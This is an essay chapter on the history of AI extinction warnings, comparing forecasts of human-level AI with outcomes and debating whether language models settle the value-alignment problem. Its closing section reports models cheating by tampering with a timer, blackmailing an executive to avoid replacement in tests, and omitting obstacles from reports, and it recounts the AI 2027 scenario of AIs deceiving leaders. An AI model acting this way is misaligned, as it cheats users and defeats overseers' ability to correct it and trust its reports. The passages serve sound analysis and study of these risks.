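On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about the details could sign, and it did not mention superintelligence, timing or any particular policy. Gleiberman lists the centre among the organisations that received money from effective altruist funders, so the old network helped to arrange the statement, even though many signatories had never belonged to it.

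Governments soon responded. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park that November. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the next major statement, a much stronger one that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Other signatories included people with no connection to the field, such as Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

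In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned with AI that does AI research, the mechanism Good described in 1959.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems could exceed human ability, and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In the proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to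 game, though he offered to cooperate.

Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2015 Altman had justified starting a company by arguing that nobody could stop the technology. The new position also departs from Bostrom's early work, in which he counted never reaching a posthuman future as an existential catastrophe. Their position is still only a proposal, and shared limits could also keep competitors from overtaking the leading companies.

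Ahmed has linked much of the AI safety field's urgency to American fears that China will build AGI first, according to the notes to the podcast interview *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*. By late 2026, official voices in China were also warning about AI's dangers. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

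## Forecast dates and how they turned out

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Many who followed him also gave dates, and as of December 2026 some have passed and others are close. These dates are among the few claims in this history that can be checked against events, but the extinction argument doesn't depend on them, since a machine that arrives thirty years late could be just as dangerous.

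Some of the best-known dates were targets or hardware forecasts, not forecasts of human-level AI. Yudkowsky set 2010 as a target for a seed AI, and wrote that it was "not the most likely date". Other dates were forecasts of when a computer would match the brain's raw processing power, whether or not anyone knew how to program it.

A hardware forecast is correct if a machine of the stated power existed at the stated price by the stated date. A reasonable standard for human-level AI is that it can do nearly all the intellectual work of skilled people at least as well as they can. A forecast with a range of dates remains undecided until the range ends.

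### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because researchers understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job:

1. A human retina reports edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each report. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
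3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec compared his figure for the brain with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the comparison is weak support for his figure.

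The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the brain on this estimate. Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he looked for the year when enough power would cost about $1,000. Personal computers had reached roughly 100 MIPS, or 10^8 instructions per second, in 1997. They had to improve a millionfold, which takes about 20 doublings. If *B* is the brain's power in instructions per second and *D* is the doubling time in years, the date is

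1997 + *D* × log₂(*B* / 10^8).

| Doubling time | *B* = 10^12 | *B* = 10^14 (Moravec) | *B* = 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 |
| 18 months | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 24 months | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |

Moravec predicted that computers would match the brain's power in the 2020s. If his estimate of the brain's power is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the date moves by only 7 to 13 years, depending on how quickly computing power doubles. People who disagreed greatly about the brain could therefore still give similar dates. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where most participants expected computers to match the brain's power in 10 to 40 years. But a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take 50 years if computing power doubled every 18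 months.

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain rose by a factor of 100 between 1974 and 1999. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in 1974 he had put the brain at 10^12 operations per second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected it to take about twenty years, with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In *Mind Children* (1988) he used 10^13 operations per second and expected a machine that fast to cost $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. In *Robot* (1999) he used 10^14 and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030. The forecast date hardly changed between the two books because computers had improved faster than he expected.

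### Kurzweil's price curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) counted the connections between brain cells instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He also plotted how much calculation $1,000 had bought throughout the twentieth century. That amount had doubled every three years before 1950 and was now doubling about every year, and he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. On this curve, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain in about 2023. He acknowledged that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", though he expected scientists to learn the software by studying the brain.

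His date for the Singularity extends the same curve, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it from his 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world spends $10^12 a year on computing, so each year's new machines perform at least 10^26 calculations per second. This is about the total for all human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, and each year's machines have a billion times the power of all human brains.

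Kurzweil called only the third step the Singularity, when machines would have a billionfold advantage over humanity in 2045. AI Impacts, a research project that studies such forecasts, could find no reason why the disruption should wait until then, since he expected machines to equal humanity a decade earlier. The 2045 date therefore depends on his personal judgement about how much computing would be disruptive enough, which can't be derived from the trend in computing prices.

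Both men's hardware forecasts can be checked against Kurzweil's more recent chart. In an interview, Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, he said that a dollar bought 130 billion calculations per second in 2023, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. This is slightly above Moravec's estimate for the brain and about 150 times below Kurzweil's own. The machine was a Google computer built for neural networks, and Moravec thought a general-purpose machine might need ten times the resources of a specialised one. But price-performance has doubled roughly every 15 months since 1997, so even a tenfold increase in the computing power needed would delay Moravec's date only to about 2027, still within the 2020s. At the same pace, $1,000 would buy computing power equal to Kurzweil's estimate for the brain in about 2032.

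### The forecasts and their outcomes

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gave dates for when the fastest supercomputers, regardless of price, would match the brain's processing power. Bostrom took his lower estimate of that power, 10^14 operations per second, from Moravec, and reached his upper estimate, 10^17, by counting the signals between neurons. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005 and the American machine Summit passed the upper one in 2018, both within the periods he had given. The paper also outlined "the case" for superhuman AI by 2033. In 2008 Bostrom added that he had meant only the arguments in favour, and that he put the chance below 50 per cent.

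Vinge, in contrast, gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He did so because Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising AI within thirty years for the previous thirty years.

According to *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), DeepMind's Shane Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 2018 to 2036. In December 2025 he still gave an even chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to Frontier Voices, an archive of statements by prominent people in AI.

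| Author and year | Claim | Date given | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Superhuman AI | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | $10,000 buys 10^13 operations per second | About 2020 or 2030 | Hardware | Hit, before 2020 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" | 2023, but no surprise until after 2030 | Superhuman AI | Missed 2023; the longer range is undecided |
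| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputers reach 10^14, then 10^17, operations per second | 2004–2008, then 2015–2024 | Hardware | Both hit |
| Bostrom, 1998 | There is a "case" for superhuman AI | By 2033 | Argument for a date | Undecided |
| Moravec, 1998 and 1999 | $1,000 buys 10^14 operations per second | 2020s; about 2030 | Hardware | Hit, about 2023 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Humanlike robots are possible | Before 2050 | Human-level AI | Undecided |
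| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Finish a seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $4,000 computer matches the brain | 2019 | Hardware | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | AI passes the Turing test and can do anything a person can | 2029 | Human-level AI | Undecided |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | About 2023 | Hardware | Missed by a factor of about 150 |
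| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Superhuman AI | Undecided |
| Legg, 2009 | Human-level AI | 2025–2028 | Human-level AI | Undecided |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | AI exceeds human intelligence | End of the 2020s | Superhuman AI | Undecided |

### How close AI is to human level

AI has surpassed nearly all human experts in mathematics. Researchers used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

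ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent with the standard test setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

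The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the standard for human-level AI. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025.

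Human-level AI has not arrived by this standard, since the best reported agent still falls short of a professional on nearly three in five projects. But after such a rise in thirteen months, Legg's forecast of 2028 and Kurzweil's of 2029 are both plausible. Neither the index nor the mathematics covers physical work, which Moravec's robots would also have to do.

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on its wording. In a 2024 interview that ZME Science quotes, Kurzweil said AI would match the most skilled people "in most respects" by 2029, but might need a few more years for skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. That is easier to satisfy than the forecast quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, that AI will "do everything that any human being can do". IEEE Spectrum had criticized him years earlier in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. His forecast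 for 2045 has also become more modest. He used to expect people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, but the publisher's summary of his book *The Singularity is Nearer* gives the figure as a millionfold.

Vinge's claim is undecided for a different reason. He expected superhuman minds to set off runaway progress. A machine that proves famous theorems is superhuman at something, but nobody has shown that runaway progress is happening.

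### Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions

A few famous forecasts are a poor sample, because people remember the striking ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. They reported four main findings:

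- The experts contradicted one another, often by fifty years.
- 21 of 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones put AI 16 to 25 years ahead.
- The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.
- People did not tend to predict AI just in time to save them from death, as the so-called Maes-Garreau law suggests. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

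Armstrong and Sotala thought people can estimate how long a task will take if it needs only money and effort, but not if it needs a new idea. Their example of a task that needs a new idea was solving the Riemann hypothesis.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, so Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Many did place AI about twenty years away, most often in the groups closest to the transhumanists. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 per cent among AGI researchers, 47 per cent among futurists, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among everyone else.

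Grace's project also removed duplicates, survey results and predictions about other things, which left 65 predictions. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and about 2030 for futurists. These groups contained only 13, 16 and 6 people, respectively.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys are a better guide to ordinary opinion than public statements, because people who expect something dramatic are more likely to announce it. AI Impacts found that the median dates in surveys were about a decade later than the dates in public statements from similar groups.

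In the early decades, ordinary researchers predicted AI's arrival better than the people who made public forecasts. The six public predictions from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away, and all failed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a survey from the 1970s was less optimistic. Most of the computer scientists surveyed thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right.

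Later surveys may have erred in the other direction, giving dates that were too late. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), MIT Technology Review's notice for a talk by Kurzweil, states that experts 25 years earlier had expected human-level AI to take 100 years. This seems exaggerated, since the median forecast at a 2006 AI conference was 2056. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2058 in a 2016 survey and by 2060 in a 2019 one. People who took part in both surveys moved their date from 2062 to 2076, shortly before language models improved dramatically.

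Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave an even chance of machines being able to outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the team's survey of the previous year. Asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they answered 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests many respondents had no settled view.

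People with a record of accurate short-range forecasts were more doubtful still. *Superforecasters*, as researchers call them, gave AGI only a 13 per cent chance by 2070 in a forecasting tournament, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

### Better forecasts or earlier guesses

If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the forecasts by Kurzweil, Legg and the typical AGI researcher will have been within a few years of the right date, and those in the 2016 and 2019 surveys will have been almost thirty years too late. Some of the gap is explained by the demanding standard the surveys used. But since 2022, the field's forecasts have moved closer to those of the transhumanist and singularitarian communities in response to events, and the benchmark results of 2026 also suggest earlier dates.

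This doesn't prove the communities had more insight. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that if only the most optimistic people enter a field, its members will expect success too early even when nobody's reasoning is biased. A group that always expects AI in twenty years will also be right once. If AI arrives in 2030, the group's 2010 forecast will have been correct, even though the same forecast was wrong in 1970 and 1990.

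Kurzweil and Legg deserve credit for keeping to their dates as the years passed, but their supporting forecasts were too optimistic. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 150 times as much computing in 2023 as it actually did. Legg thought computers performing 10^18 operations per second would be commonplace by 2020, but the first to reach that speed in the standard test did so in 2022. In 2011 he forecast an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learnt rather than programmed. DeepMind's Gato, which combined several of these abilities, appeared in 2022. If their main dates prove right, it will be partly because companies spent billions of dollars on computing instead of waiting for cheap machines.

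The communities did have the advantage of a method. Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on a trend that had lasted for decades, and anyone could check their arithmetic. Armstrong's *[LINK] The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* later examined five predictions, including Kurzweil's from 1999, and concluded that models generally do better than expert judgement. The trend in computing was a better guide than the intuitions of most AI researchers after 2000, even though it could not show how much computing power intelligence would need.

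## How earlier predictions shaped the reception of recent AI

Some transhumanists and singularitarians may prove right about when human-level AI arrives, but they were much less successful at predicting how people would build it. Moravec and Kurzweil at least expected AI to follow from cheap computing power, but Yudkowsky developed his warnings while planning something very different, a program that would rewrite its own code. People therefore disagree about whether the AI of the 2020s confirms the old warnings or shows that they were about a different kind of AI.

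### The machine they expected and the machine that came

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would take "original, brilliant coding" and much careful design. He rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced new ideas in fields from games to chip design.

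Today's language models come much closer to the approach he rejected. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that a language model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, trained by predicting the missing last word in a sequence of text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right word more likely next time. Companies repeat this over an enormous amount of human writing, then train the model further to follow instructions.

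Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, did not foresee this either. He admired Cyc, Lenat's later project, in which people enter facts by hand as logical statements. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate, puts the number of statements at 25 million. Hanson shared Lenat's view that "architecture is overrated" and that machines learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He was right that knowledge would matter more than clever design, but the models got that knowledge from text that people had written for one another.

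| | What Yudkowsky expected around 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Programmers invent a complicated mind | Training adjusts billions of numbers in a fairly simple network |
| Builders | A small private team, after he dropped his open-source plan | Rich companies with huge data centres |
| Source of progress | The program rewrites itself, starting from below human ability | Larger networks, more data and more computing; AI's help with research came later |
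| Early commercial use | Helping programmers write and debug software | Coding agents became one of the most successful uses of AI |

Yudkowsky deserves more credit than he usually gets for predicting that AI would enter the economy as a low-profile programming tool before it did anything dramatic. He called source code the "ancestral savannah" of machine intelligence.

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a published online chat from September 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged the biggest surprise. He had not expected such simple designs to produce systems with general abilities, or those systems to improve so quickly with more computing power. But he thought this put reality "way to the further Eliezer side" of his old debate with Hanson, because it showed that abilities could rise fast even without self-improvement.

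AI abilities did rise fast, as Yudkowsky had predicted, but his detailed explanation of why they would was wrong. Progress was also less concentrated in one place than he had expected, because it required so much computing. Several companies now have systems of similar strength, which is closer to what Hanson expected. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told him that his early writing on self-improvement had the wrong focus. Yudkowsky still expected an intelligence explosion, but was confident of one only once machines were well above the level of a genius like John von Neumann.

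Other parts of the old argument don't depend on how people build AI. An AI that can do AI research might still speed up its own development, and a system with unusual aims would still have reason to resist correction. The change of method arguably made premise 2 more worrying, because nobody can yet read a network's aims from its numbers.

A few researchers think the original picture will still come true. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argued that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that somebody will eventually find. He cited the human brain, whose basic design fits into a small genome yet lets people invent farming, computers and rockets. He expected the new kind of AI to need about as much hardware as one gaming computer, and thought it might take no more than 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive result to superintelligence. Byrnes estimated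 that over 95 per cent of people working on AI safety think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, and that many find the older story laughable.

Byrnes also predicted that language models would never carry out very ambitious projects alone, such as building a billion-dollar company. But in November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which he had given as an example of a problem that stayed unsolved despite a large reward. The proof makes it harder to believe that today's AI lacks something essential to intelligence, though running a company for years is a different kind of test.

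### Pessimism and optimism from the same evidence

Yudkowsky became more pessimistic as AI improved. In the 2021 chat he called the situation "incredibly grim" and did not think hard work alone could fix it. He advised people to prepare for an unforeseen "miracle", and otherwise to try to die with more dignity. He thought the main difficulty was technical. If a careful company built a human-level AI first, it would, in his view, have between three months and two years before somebody else built one. In that time it would have to make its AI both safe and powerful enough to stop everyone else. By 2023 he was arguing on the podcast *Bankless* that AI was almost certain to end humanity.

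The published chat opens with a statement by his colleague Nate Soares, who put the chance of human-level AI by 2070 at around 85 per cent. Soares observed that people had once called human-level AI distant because computers could not recognise images, play Go or help programmers, and that computers could now do all of these. He thought the remaining obstacles were mostly vague, and that a machine really good at programming or proving theorems would be very close to human-level AI.

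Machines can now do both, so this claim can be tested. If Soares was right, human-level AI should be extremely close. If agents still fail at many ordinary jobs several years from now, he will have underestimated how far a machine can get in mathematics and programming without being able to do everything else.

Kurzweil remained an optimist after seeing the same progress. He kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he still expected people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s. The book discusses the dangers of AI, but he expects people to manage them. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil agree that machines will become far more capable than today's humans. They disagree about what goals those machines will have and whether people will merge with them in time. Higher scores on tests of ability therefore can't settle their disagreement, and each can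 take such scores as confirmation of his own view.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best-known recent forecast of an intelligence explosion, in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents take over programming and then AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, the AIs deceive world leaders and kill everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres. The American vice-president, JD Vance, seemed to refer to the scenario in an interview, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a report in *The Guardian*. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction.

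The group has repeatedly revised its dates, and the changes are hard to follow because it uses several milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI so capable that a company would rather depend entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

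| Date | New evidence or method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Original scenario | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 |
| December 2025 | A model that includes shortages of electricity, data centres and chips | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| February 2026 | A check of the 2025 predictions | Superintelligence in mid-2029 if progress keeps to the measured pace |
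| April 2026 | Faster progress in coding | Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Estimates based on programmers' productivity and company revenue | Slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | An outside estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The December dates come from *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese editor's account of the new model. Two months later, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

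In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mostly to the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person one year, instead of three, with 80 per cent reliability.

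A simplified calculation shows how much such judgements matter. Suppose a model can complete one-hour tasks reliably, a working year has 2,000 hours, and the doubling time stays constant:

- Three years of work is 6,000 hours, which is about 12.6 doublings away. At 5.5 months each, they take almost six years.
- One year of work is 2,000 hours, or about 11 doublings. At 4 months each, they take less than four years.

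Two reasonable changes therefore move the date by about two years. The group's own model is more complicated, because the doublings might also get faster. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called it a huge weakness that nobody knows what task length an automated coder requires, or whether any finite length would be enough.

On 10 November 2026 the group said that the intelligence explosion would probably begin in 2027 after all. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Those figures put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario.

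If the estimate is right, it is much stronger evidence for an explosion than Google DeepMind's report of the previous month, which found no significant speed-up. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and the share due to AI was a guess. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their mistakes and revising their forecast in both directions. But the forecast moved back by several years and then forward again within eleven months, so it is too uncertain for anyone to plan around a particular year. The revisions concern only premise 1. According to Antena 3, the December version no longer gave a date for humanity's destruction.

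### AI as a normal technology

Some critics think old hopes and fears lead people to see a Singularity in ordinary technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they do not use "normal" to mean unimportant. They object that both optimists and pessimists treat AI as "akin to a separate species", and they cite Bostrom's work as an example.

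The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from its first use in 1955. In her view, scientists who talk about thinking machines take advantage of their audiences' familiarity with science fiction. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likewise notes that researchers dispute both ideas behind AGI, intelligence and generality.

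Others dismiss the technology itself. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples, including the novelist Cory Doctorow's description of AI as "just a word guessing program". This is roughly how a language model produces text, but it doesn't limit what the model can do. To guess the next line of a correct proof, a program has to work out what follows from the previous lines, and such programs have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

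On the same day that the *AI 2027* group moved its forecast forward, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and said they expected it to keep improving quickly. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new ability and its effects on society. They think many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, take the potential seriously but not the obstacles. Other people consider only the obstacles and try to protect existing institutions from change.

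Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them unsafe, rather than ignoring the trials or treating the delay as unavoidable. They also take the idea of AI automating AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

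Their evidence about research bears directly on the *AI 2027* forecast, and the two groups should be able to settle much of that disagreement by repeating the tests. The obstacles to AI's wider effects are less reassuring about extinction. Regulators and cautious customers slow down a company that wants to sell a medicine because it needs their consent, but an AI that had escaped its makers' control would not ask for it. Such an AI would still need electricity, factories and time to build things, and these physical obstacles matter most for premise 3. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient to AI's dangers partly because they don't expect that efforts to make every AI safe will be enough.

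### Whether language models refute the claim that values are hard to instil

Because language models seem to understand what people want, many people have concluded that the earlier warnings were about a different kind of machine. In the earlier thought experiments, a powerful system often does something absurd because nobody specified its goal correctly. In one by Yudkowsky, a wish-granting machine gets someone's mother out of a building by a method that kills her. A chatbot asked how to rescue her would not suggest that method.

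In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, gave the criticism its most careful form. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separated three tasks:

- *Understanding:* the machine can predict what people value.
- *Specification:* people have something they can consult that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
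- *Motivation:* the machine actually tries to bring about the good outcomes.

Barnett argued that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had treated specification and motivation as two separate hard problems, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had gone a long way towards solving specification. Anyone could describe a situation to it and get a sensible moral judgement in plain language. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

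He supported this with old quotations. In 2016 Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares called a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that Barnett had missed a step in the argument. He said the complexity of human values matters because somebody has to get all of it into the machine's preferences, which is harder to do with complicated values than with simple ones. Getting it into the machine's predictions, he said, is much easier. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be a real part of the machine, but they were never the reason nobody could build one. He admitted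 that he had not expected anything like GPT-4, and said he would have worded his old explanations differently if he had. Barnett answered that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was attacking.

One commenter suggested that GPT-4 makes the goal short to state, because a programmer could tell a new machine to ask GPT-4 what is good. Another objected that "call a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. A third thought this comparison was unfair, because someone on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and have access to all of its information.

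The most serious objection was that knowledge makes harmful goals easier to describe too. Suppose training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the examples, and each extra bit of information needed to describe a goal makes it half as likely. In a machine that knows nothing about people, the intended goal might take 1,000 bits to describe and some harmful goal 990. The harmful goal is then 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely. A machine that already has the relevant concepts might need only 30 bits for the intended goal and 20 for the harmful one, but the harmful goal is still about 1,000 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and the gap might just as well favour the intended goal. Knowing that a machine understands human values therefore isn't enough to predict which goal training will produce.

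Barnett was right that language models undercut an important assumption in many of the older arguments, that designers would have to fix a machine's goals before it could understand what those designers meant. In 2010 someone remarked online that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Language models understood English sentences long before they could control anything, so people can use that understanding while the machines are still weak. But Yudkowsky was right that this leaves the problem of motivation open, and his story of the smiling mannequins had been about that problem since 2003.

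A year later Barnett regretted some careless wording and made a simpler claim, that language models usually do what their users mean. Researchers can test this claim because it concerns behaviour.

Recent AI behaves well in ordinary use. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer explains that he wanted to reconsider his estimate of the danger from AI after seeing how capable yet friendly the coding program Claude Code had become. Byrnes still expected a later kind of AI to be ruthless. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its newest models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than its previous model.

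The failures are also revealing, because they rarely resemble the enchanted broom:

- In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. When METR's researchers asked the model ten times whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no every time.
- The same month, in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic described placing 16 leading models in a fictional company. In one test, a model learns from e-mails that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Several models blackmailed him in most trials, sometimes after writing that this would be unethical.
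- OpenAI's November 2026 models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, in two of its tests.

In a *New York Times* interview quoted by *Prospect*, Kokotajlo said, "We're catching our AIs lying", and he thought the systems knew their statements were false. Whether a language model can lie in the full sense is debatable. But in the first two cases, the model could state what people wanted and did something else. This fits Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference much better than it fits the older stories about misunderstood wishes.

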